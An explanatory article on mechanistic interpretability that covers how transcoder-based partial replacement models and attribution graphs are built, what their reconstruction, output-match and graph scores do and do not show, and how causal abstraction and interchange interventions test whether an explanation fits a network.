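# When partial replacement models support valid claims about a neural network's mechanisms

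## What is a partial replacement model?

A partial replacement model is a neural network in which researchers have replaced some components with substitutes that are easier to interpret and left the rest unchanged. They train each substitute to imitate the component it replaces, then study the hybrid instead of the original model, which is usually a large language model. Researchers use these hybrids in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by describing the computations inside it.

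Much of the current work follows two papers that the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, to describe how the model plans rhymes, answers factual questions and refuses harmful requests.

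### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, with normalisation left out, as

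$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters layer $\ell$. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector (its embedding) plus everything the layers have written so far. This is also why swapping parts is feasible at all: a substitute only has to write roughly the same vector into the stream as the part it displaces.

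Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head first computes an attention pattern, a table of weights that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The head then applies a fixed linear map to the information from those tokens and uses the weights to combine the results. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but the rest of the head is linear if the pattern is held constant.

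The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a larger set of numbers, the neurons, passes each neuron through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size before a component reads it. That measure changes with the input, so normalisation is nonlinear too.

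It is hard to explain an MLP by describing what each neuron responds to, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each fires on several concepts with nothing obvious in common. According to the superposition hypothesis, a popular explanation, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions and so spread each concept across many neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

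### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wider and sparser imitation of an MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Given the MLP's input $x$, their transcoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in $W_{enc}$, its encoder vector, determines how strongly it fires, and its column in $W_{dec}$, its decoder vector, is what it writes when it does. ReLU turns negative values into zero, which leaves most features silent on any given token. Training adjusts only the transcoder, and minimises

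$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises poor imitation of the MLP's output, and the right-hand term penalises activity. The number $\lambda_1$ sets their relative weight. The formula includes the MLP's output but not the steps the MLP took to compute it.

Researchers find out what a feature responds to by looking at the text that activates it most. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 random features of one transcoder and judged 41 of them interpretable. They made these judgments without knowing whether the examples came from the transcoder or a rival method. In the small model GPT-2, the tokens that contribute most to one early feature include "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it seems to detect Eastern European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

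The alternative was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations at a single point in the network into features. If there is one on each side of an MLP, the MLP's nonlinearity is still between them, so the link between two features depends on the input. A transcoder replaces the nonlinearity. On a single token, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is then the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This dot product is the same for every input.

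It is now less clear how much transcoders improve on neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder both line up with a single neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, these "neuron features" produced 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activations, depending on model size. Neurons were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, though they became harder to interpret when weaker activations were included. Transcoders were clearly better at capturing very specific concepts. In a search for units that fire on a particular two-word phrase, the best transcoder feature did so for about three quarters of the phrases, and the best neuron for almost none.

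### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

The transcoders above are per-layer transcoders (PLTs): each reads at one layer and writes to that layer's MLP output only. Ameisen and colleagues instead built a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let $x^\ell$ be the original model's residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of its MLP there. The feature activations are

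$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and passes the others through unchanged. The reconstruction of the MLP output adds up what the features of this layer and of every earlier layer write to it:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty over all $L$ layers and all $N$ features per layer:

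$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2, \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ is the concatenation of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors, and the researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, further increases in its activation add little to the penalty. The penalty therefore approximates a count of active features.

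For a PLT, the sum in the reconstruction has only one term, which comes from the features of layer $\ell$. When a model carries one concept through many layers, PLTs need a copy of the feature at each layer, while a single CLT feature can write to all of them. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT. But a CLT over 17 layers needs 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for a set of PLTs, and Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take roughly 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor. PLTs remain in use, for example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of the Qwen-3 models that uses 163,840 features per layer.

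### From replacement model to local replacement model

The replacement model is the network run with $\hat{y}^\ell$ in place of $y^\ell$ at every layer, which requires a transcoder for every MLP. Its attention layers still compute their own patterns from the current residual stream. Errors build up because each imperfect reconstruction changes the input to the next layer, where the transcoder receives activations unlike those it was trained on. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer test model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts.

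That is a loose fit for a stand-in, so Ameisen and colleagues build a tighter one for each prompt they study. They run the original model on a prompt $p$ and store its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and, for every layer and token, the reconstruction error

$$\varepsilon^\ell(p) = y^\ell(p) - \hat{y}^\ell(p)$$

The local replacement model uses the stored patterns and denominators instead of computing new ones. Its MLP output at layer $\ell$ is $\hat{y}^\ell + \varepsilon^\ell(p)$. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the technique to image-generating diffusion models, describes this model as the base model with three substitutions, none of which changes its output on that input.

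Both models start from the same embeddings. With the same attention pattern and the same denominators, attention adds the same vector to both streams. The transcoder then receives the same input as when the researchers computed the error, so it produces the same $\hat{y}$, and adding the error gives $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$. The two streams are therefore identical when they enter the next layer, and the same argument applies at each layer up to the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token.

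That argument holds however poor the transcoder is. If a transcoder always wrote zero, the error term would equal the whole MLP output, and the match would still be exact even though the transcoder explained nothing. An exact match on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones.

It also holds only for that prompt. Suppose the original MLP writes 1.0 along some direction on prompt $p$ and the transcoder writes 0.8, so the stored error is 0.2. On another prompt, the original writes 0.5 and the transcoder writes 0.6. Adding the stored error raises the total to 0.8, which is further from the original than the transcoder's output alone. The stored error can also make the output less accurate on the original prompt if a researcher changes a feature partway through the computation. Ameisen and colleagues compare this construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches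 a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

| | Original model | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | $y^\ell$ | $\hat{y}^\ell$ | $\hat{y}^\ell$ plus the stored error |
| Attention patterns | computed afresh | computed afresh | stored from the original's run |
| Normalisation denominators | computed afresh | computed afresh | stored from the original's run |
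| Agreement with the original | – | approximate, on any prompt | exact, on one prompt |

### How to read an attribution graph

Freezing patterns and denominators has a second purpose. With those held constant, the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model is each feature's own threshold. What reaches a feature before the threshold, its preactivation, is a plain sum of contributions from earlier in the network, and researchers can list them one by one. An attribution graph is that list drawn as a network. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

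$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the two features read. The matrix $J$ gathers every linear route from the place where the source writes to the place where the target reads, whether straight along the residual stream or through attention heads with their frozen patterns. Put in words, the edge weight is the amount of the target's preactivation that came directly from the source on this prompt. Influence that passes through a third feature appears as a path of several edges.

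One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, provided the software blocks the pass at every nonlinearity (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). The open-source library *circuit-tracer* does this for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because they are stored constants with no cause inside the graph. The graph also omits any effect that a feature has by changing attention patterns.

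Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes that carry about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. They then manually group features with similar roles into "supernodes".

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model cannot have memorised the acronym. The simplified graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features that respond to "Digital" feed features that promote a D in the right position of the acronym, and features for the other two words do the same for A and G. These letter features feed others that promote "DAG" as a whole and raise that token's logit. Features that mark the text as an acronym also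 contribute. Three separate features fire on "Digital", for different spellings and contexts, but only the word's initial D matters on this prompt, so the researchers merge them into one supernode. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by shaping the attention patterns.

### Three ways of being partial

"Partial replacement model" is a descriptive term, not the name of an established architecture, and usage varies. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an outside replication of Anthropic's method, reserves "full replacement model" for a network in which CLT reconstructions replace every MLP output, even though such a network keeps its original attention layers. A replacement can be partial because it covers only some layers, only some component types or only part of the signal, and often more than one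 of these applies.

A replacement can cover only some of the layers. Dunefsky and colleagues tested each transcoder by swapping it in for a single MLP and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the term "partial replacements" for swapping the first $k$ layers, the last $k$ or just one. A network with $L$ layers allows $2^L$ combinations of original and replaced layers, or about 268 million for their 28-layer model, which is too many to test them all. Unusually, each of their substitutes imitates only the difference that training for step-by-step reasoning made to an MLP, and runs alongside the MLP from before that training.

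Others cover every layer but replace only one type of component. CLTs and PLTs replace MLPs but not attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which replaces a layer's attention heads with thousands of sparsely active ones that each write along a single direction. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia can now generate graphs from such models for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, according to its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

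Finally, substitutes may replace every MLP but reproduce only part of the MLPs' output, with stored error terms supplying the rest. Every local replacement model works this way. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the model's exact match with the original network on a fixed prompt to the error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoders fail to capture.

A standard attribution graph is partial in two ways: it replaces only some types of component, and it uses error terms to make up for what the replacements miss. When a paper reports that a replacement model reproduces the original's output, the reader therefore needs to know whether that model includes error terms. The replacement for the 18-layer model reproduced the output about half the time without error terms, but is guaranteed to do so with them because they correct any difference.

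### From the substitute to the original

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Strictly, this is a finding about the local replacement model. People want to know whether Haiku itself computes "Texas" as an intermediate step or has memorised which city name follows such a sentence.

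Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs provide only hypotheses about the underlying model, and they follow up by suppressing features in Haiku itself. To infer that the original model works the way the replacement does, we need a further premise, which is that the replacement reaches its result by the same intermediate steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues call this property "mechanistic faithfulness". Matching the original's output on the prompt does not establish it. A pocket calculator and a printed multiplication table give the same products, but a correct account of how one works would be false of the other.

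## What do reconstruction and output-matching scores measure?

Researchers who identify circuits in a replacement model usually first report a few scores to show that it is a good substitute for the original. These scores measure different things, so a replacement can do well on one and badly on another.

| Score | What it compares | On which inputs | What changes inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
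| Reconstruction error (MSE, FVU) | the substitute's output and the original component's output | activations recorded from the original model | nothing |
| Sparsity (L0) | nothing; it counts active features | the same recorded activations | nothing |
| Top-token agreement and KL divergence | the two models' next-token predictions | whole prompts | substitutes take the place of original components |
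| Replacement and completeness scores | influence from features or tokens and influence from error nodes | one prompt at a time | nothing beyond the set-up of the local replacement model |

### Reconstruction error and sparsity

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between the MLP's output $y$ and the substitute's output $\hat{y}$. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers and between models, so researchers usually divide it by the variance of the original output. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained:

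$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average output over the test tokens. A perfect substitute has an FVU of 0, one that always outputs $\bar{y}$ has an FVU of 1, and worse substitutes can score above 1. L0 is the average number of features active on a token.

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model has 10 million features. Its normalised error, averaged over layers, was about 11.5 per cent, with an L0 of 88. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and did worse, with an error of 21.7 per cent and an L0 of 235. These errors are fractions of variance, which is a squared quantity, so the error vectors are relatively longer than these percentages. At 11.5 per cent, the error vector is typically about a third as long as the output's deviation from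 its mean ($\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$), and for Haiku it is nearly half as long.

Reconstruction error and L0 need to be interpreted together, because a weaker sparsity penalty lets more features fire, which lowers the error. An MLP's own neurons reproduce its output perfectly if all of them count as features, but that explains nothing. Researchers therefore compare errors at a similar L0, or plot error against L0. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, CLTs did better than PLTs, and both did much better than neurons with their weak activations set to zero.

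During these measurements, the original model runs as normal. The transcoder receives each layer's recorded input but does not pass its output to later layers, so errors do not build up as they do in a running replacement model.

### Output match

To measure output match, researchers run the replacement model on whole prompts and compare its predictions with the original's. Let $p_n(v)$ be the probability that the original gives to token $v$ on prompt $n$, and $q_n(v)$ the probability that the replacement gives to it. Over $N$ prompts,

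$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v p_n(v) = \arg\max_v q_n(v)\right], \qquad D_{KL}(p_n \,\Vert\, q_n) = \sum_v p_n(v)\,\log\frac{p_n(v)}{q_n(v)}$$

Top-token agreement is the share of prompts on which both models rank the same token first. KL divergence compares the full distributions and is zero only if they are identical. A replacement can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the original gives two tokens 51 and 49 per cent and the replacement gives them 49 and 51, the top tokens differ but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the original gives 99 and 1 per cent and the replacement 55 and 45, the top tokens agree but the KL divergence is 0.54.

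Ameisen and colleagues measured the 18-layer model's 50 per cent agreement on a deliberately difficult test set. They sampled text at random from a public dataset and kept only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, to exclude "boring" tokens, where there is little to explain.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report a much higher figure. They study how Qwen-3 models extract facts about a user, update stored facts and answer questions from them. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the top tokens agreed on 98.7 per cent of prompts, and the average KL divergence over the 100 highest logits was 0.0004. Agreement for the three larger models was between 97.3 and 98.7 per cent. There were 50 prompts for each of the three operations, so the best and worst models differ by two prompts out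 of 150.

Mao and colleagues use prompts that follow fixed templates, and they compare predictions only for the token right after a fixed opening. In the update task, for instance, the prompt tells the model to choose between ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE, and ends where one of those words belongs. A replacement model can go wrong in far fewer ways there than in the middle of a patent application or a film script, so the scores don't show that Qwen's transcoders are twice as good as Anthropic's.

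The choice of prompts alone can change the score a lot. For example, a replacement might agree with the original on 50 per cent of uncertain tokens and 95 per cent of easy ones. It would score 50 per cent on a test set of only uncertain tokens, but 80 per cent on one where two thirds of the tokens are easy.

A second problem with the comparison is that Mao and colleagues do not say in their description of this test whether they added the stored reconstruction errors back or froze the attention patterns. If they did both, the two models should agree on every prompt apart from rounding, and we could learn nothing about the transcoders from the 98.7 per cent figure.

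They found no circuit for extracting or retrieving facts in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and they cite the 98.7 per cent score to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. Even taken at face value, the score may not rule that out. They tested for a circuit by switching off the top ten features and checking whether the prediction changed. A transcoder could produce the right token but spread the relevant information over hundreds of features, so that removing ten makes little difference.

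### Scores computed from the attribution graph

Local replacement models match the original exactly on their own prompt, so output match cannot tell a good one from a bad one. Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how far the match depends on error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge in the attribution graph and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Let $A_{ts}$ be the resulting share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. Adding up paths of every length gives

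$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The influence of node $s$ on the output is $w_s = \sum_t \pi_t B_{ts}$, where $t$ runs over the output tokens in the graph and $\pi_t$ is each one's probability, rescaled to sum to 1. For the output tokens themselves, $w_t = \pi_t$. The two scores are then

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} w_s, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\left(1 - \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{errors}} A_{ts}\right)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

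with $t$ in the completeness score running over all nodes that have incoming edges. In the words of *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), they are "sufficiency metrics": they measure how thoroughly the features as a whole account for the computation.

Both scores can be described using a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share. The walk ends at a token embedding or an error node, because only these have no incoming edges. The replacement score is the probability that the walk reaches an embedding by passing only through features. Completeness is the share of steps that do not land on an error node.

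Ameisen and colleagues report that, with 10 million features each, the CLT and the PLTs have similar completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Path length accounts for most of this difference. If completeness is treated as the chance that each step avoids an error, the CLT's average path of 2.3 steps avoids errors with probability $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$, and the PLTs' average path of 3.7 steps does so with probability $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. This calculation is rough, but its results are close to both published scores. Short paths raise the replacement score whether or not the original model uses the same short paths, so the CLT's higher score is not by itself a reason to think that it is closer to the original's mechanism.

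Other transcoders score in the same range. Shabalin and Piotrowski found median replacement scores between 0.40 and 0.66 for nine openly available sets. Within the Gemma 3 family, the score fell as the models grew, from 0.62 at 1 billion parameters to 0.49 at 27 billion.

These numbers describe full graphs, but readers usually see pruned ones. Ameisen and colleagues can count pruned nodes as errors, which lowers the scores. On one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 after the default pruning to 55 nodes, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter version from Neuronpedia that counts only features in a labelled group. So "completeness" can mean quite different things in two papers, even for the same prompt.

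### Where reconstruction and output match disagree

Transcoder training targets reconstruction error, on the assumption that a closer imitation makes a better replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski put this to the test with a rival built from the MLP itself. On each token they kept the $k$ neurons with the strongest activations in a layer and set the others to zero, with $k$ typically 32, 64 or 128. The result was poor at first. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, so a constant vector would have fitted the original output better. They then trained a linear correction to the pruned output $y_k$,

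$$\hat{y} = W y_k + b$$

with $W$ starting as the identity matrix. After training, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, though their FVU was still clearly higher. The pattern held across the models they tested. When they added a second learned map, straight from the layer's input, the FVU fell further (below the transcoders' level, in the cross-model comparison) and the KL divergence did not improve.

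Both results make sense once we ask which errors matter to the later layers. Let $\delta = \hat{y} - y$ be the error at one layer. Squared error is $\delta^\top \delta$, which treats all directions alike. For small errors, the KL divergence is approximately

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small change in each direction. An error of length 3 in a direction that later layers ignore adds 9 to the squared error and nothing to the KL divergence. An error of length 1 in a direction they rely on adds only 1 to the squared error but changes the prediction. Training on squared error will spend features on the first kind before the second.

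Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture is not relevant to the model's behaviour. But they trained the neurons' correction on FVU and KL divergence together and describe no matching correction for the transcoders, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from training on the score used to compare them. Still, the correction is a linear map applied to the output, so it cannot detect anything in the input that the kept neurons missed. Most of what the model needs to predict ordinary web text must therefore already be in a few dozen neurons per layer.

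Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and KL divergence are both averaged over ordinary web text, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens barely affects either score. That feature could still determine how the model responds to an unusual request. A low average on either score is therefore poor evidence that a replacement model has kept the parts that matter for rare behaviour.

The graph scores do not show which substitute is better either. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, at 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features per token did not. They class the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, a sparse autoencoder designed to describe whole turns of a conversation had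 slightly higher error on single tokens than an ordinary sparse autoencoder (0.167 against 0.162), but better graph scores when the ordinary autoencoder's features were pooled over each turn.

Training on KL divergence instead of reconstruction error would probably produce replacements that behave more like the original model. But a replacement trained only on the final output can make a mistake at layer 3 and undo it at layer 9. Ameisen and colleagues train their CLT to match the MLP output at every layer, partly because they hope this makes it harder for the CLT to reach the same answers by a different route. Researchers who want to know about intermediate steps therefore have a good reason to keep reconstruction error as at least part of the training target.

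### From good scores to a claim about mechanism

A low FVU at a low L0 supports the claim that a small number of features is enough to predict most of an MLP's output on text like the test text. High agreement supports the claim that the replacement can stand in for the original on prompts like those in the test. If the graph for a prompt has a high replacement score, most of the influence it traces runs through features that a person can inspect. Bad scores are arguably more informative than good ones. When half the influence in a graph comes from error nodes, any explanation based on the features leaves out a large part of the computation.

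None of this yet justifies the claim that the original model computes "Texas" on its way to "Austin". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* grades claims about features on a six-level scale. Causal explanations, near the top, require intervening on the feature and measuring how behaviour changes. Output-match tests do alter the network, but they replace whole components with imitations of their usual output, so they don't test any single step. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even zero reconstruction error on the training data would not guarantee the right mechanism.

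A replacement can get perfect reconstruction and output-matching scores and still compute its output differently from the original. Suppose a model copies its input $x$ into two internal variables, $u$ and $v$, and then outputs $u$. The replacement also has $u$ and $v$, but outputs $v$. On every input $u = v = x$, so the reconstruction error is zero, the top tokens always agree and the KL divergence is zero. Yet the explanation "the output comes from $v$" is true of the replacement and false of the original. No test input will expose the difference. To find it, we have to set $v$ to a value other than $x$ in both models and check whether their outputs still match.

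## What does causal abstraction require of an explanation?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a system captures the cause-and-effect structure of a more detailed description. Applied to neural networks, it requires an explanation to predict both the network's ordinary outputs and how they change when someone alters an intermediate step.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the theory with a network that adds three numbers, here called $x$, $y$ and $w$. One explanation is that the network computes $x+y$ and then adds $w$, and another is that it computes $y+w$ and then adds $x$. Both explanations predict the right output on every input, so only an intervention can distinguish them, as with the model that outputs $u$ and its replacement that outputs $v$.

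### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with a function for each that fixes its value from the values of others. The $x+y$ explanation is a causal model with an intermediate variable $A$ and an output $O$:

$$A = x + y, \qquad O = A + w$$

The $y+w$ explanation has a different intermediate variable, $B$:

$$B = y + w, \qquad O = x + B$$

A neural network is a causal model too. Each neuron is a variable, and the weights and activation functions determine its value from the values of the neurons before it.

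An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the function that normally determines it. Variables that depend on it change, and the rest stay as they were. In the $x+y$ explanation, setting $A$ to 9 on the input (1,2,3) changes the output from 6 to 12 but leaves $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 2. Researchers can intervene on a network by overwriting the values of some neurons partway through a run. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and change a network's variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

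### The commuting condition

Comparing a network with an explanation takes two translations. The state map $\tau$ turns the network's activations into values of the explanation's variables. The intervention map $\omega$ turns a change to the network into a change to the explanation. Let $\mathcal{L}_i(b)$ be the values of all the network's variables when it runs on input $b$ under intervention $i$, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the explanation. The commuting condition is

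$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_i(b)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big)$$

for every input $b$ and every intervention $i$ under consideration. The function $\delta$ translates the input, for instance from vectors into digits.

On the left, we intervene in the network, let it finish running and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then carry it out in the explanation. The two results must be the same. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the condition normally covers ordinary outputs too.

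*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduced a probabilistic version of this condition, called "exact transformation". The paper illustrates a failure of the condition with total cholesterol. Researchers once thought total cholesterol was a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. If one diet raises LDL by 20 units and another raises HDL by 20, total cholesterol changes by the same amount. A model with only that variable must therefore predict the same effect for both diets, although the real effects are opposite. An explanation of a network fails in the same way if it treats two internal states as the same when later layers respond to them differently.

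Rubenstein and colleagues also put two conditions on $\omega$. Every intervention on the simple model must be the translation of at least one intervention on the detailed model. And if one detailed intervention does everything another does, its translation must do everything the other's translation does.

Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this definition is still too permissive, because a careful choice of interventions can hide a real causal difference between models. In one of their examples, $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model, while the same two variables are independent in another. Suppose the only permitted interventions set $X_1$ in the copying model and set both variables to the same value in the independent model. If $\omega$ pairs these interventions, the results always match and each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, even though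 $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in only one of them.

They fix this by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$ instead of choosing it separately. If $\tau$ leaves $X_1$ and $X_2$ as they are, then setting $X_1$ alone in one model must correspond to setting $X_1$ alone in the other, and the results no longer match. They also define a "strong" abstraction, in which every possible intervention on the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed one.

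### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern expected a special case of strong abstraction, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It requires each variable of the explanation to have its own group of variables in the detailed model. In the version by Geiger and colleagues, an alignment map assigns to each variable $X$ of the explanation a group of neurons $\Pi_X$ and a function $\pi_X$ that reads the value of $X$ off that group. The groups may not overlap, and neurons that correspond to nothing in the explanation go into a leftover group. The alignment map fixes both translations:

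$$\tau(v) = \big(\pi_X(v_{\Pi_X})\big)_{X}, \qquad \omega(\Pi_X \leftarrow u) = \big(X \leftarrow \pi_X(u)\big)$$

Here $v_{\Pi_X}$ is the part of the network's state $v$ that belongs to the group, and the arrow means "set to". The explanation is a constructive abstraction of the network if the commuting condition holds under these two maps.

Geiger and colleagues prove that any such alignment combines three operations. In the addition network, we would drop the neurons in the leftover group, treat all the neurons that carry $x+y$ as one variable, and then merge the values of that variable that represent the same sum. The inputs (4,5,7) and (2,7,7) might produce different activations in the $x+y$ group, but both count as $A=9$. Merging them is legitimate only if the rest of the network responds to both in the same way. If the group instead had identical activations for $x+y=9$ and $x+y=10$,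 no function could recover $A$ from them, and the explanation would fail for that group.

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive, so requiring a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable seems to add a restriction that strong abstraction doesn't imply.

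### Testing the two explanations

To find out which explanation is true of the addition network, we use an interchange intervention. We choose a group of neurons $G$ that might hold the intermediate sum, and two inputs, the base (1,2,3) and the source (4,5,7). We run the network on the source and record the activations of $G$. Then we run it on the base, replace the activations of $G$ with the recorded ones, and let the later layers compute the output.

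The two explanations predict different outputs after the swap. In the $x+y$ explanation, $A$ takes its value from the source, $4+5=9$, and $w$ keeps its base value of 3, so the output is 12. In the $y+w$ explanation, $B$ becomes $5+7=12$ and $x$ keeps its base value of 1, so the output is 13. An output of 12 from the network would therefore show that $G$ does not hold $y+w$, and an output of 13 would show that it does not hold $x+y$.

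The choice of inputs matters. Geiger, Lu and colleagues used the source (4,5,6) in their own illustration, which had no rival explanation. With that source, both explanations here would predict 12. The source (4,5,7) separates them but leaves other possibilities open, as this table shows for the base (1,2,3):

| What the network uses $G$ for | Output with source (4,5,7) | Output with source (4,6,8) |
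|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 | 9 |
| $y$ | 9 | 10 |
| $w$ | 10 | 11 |
| $x+y$ | 12 | 13 |
| $x+w$ | 13 | 14 |
| $y+w$ | 13 | 15 |
| $x+y+w$ | 16 | 18 |

An output of 13 with the source (4,5,7) would fit both $x+w$ and $y+w$, while the source (4,6,8) gives a different output for every row. Even then, one result could be a coincidence. To establish that $G$ plays the role of $A$, the prediction has to hold for every pair of base and source, a million in all for digits from 0 to 9. A similar test has to locate $w$.

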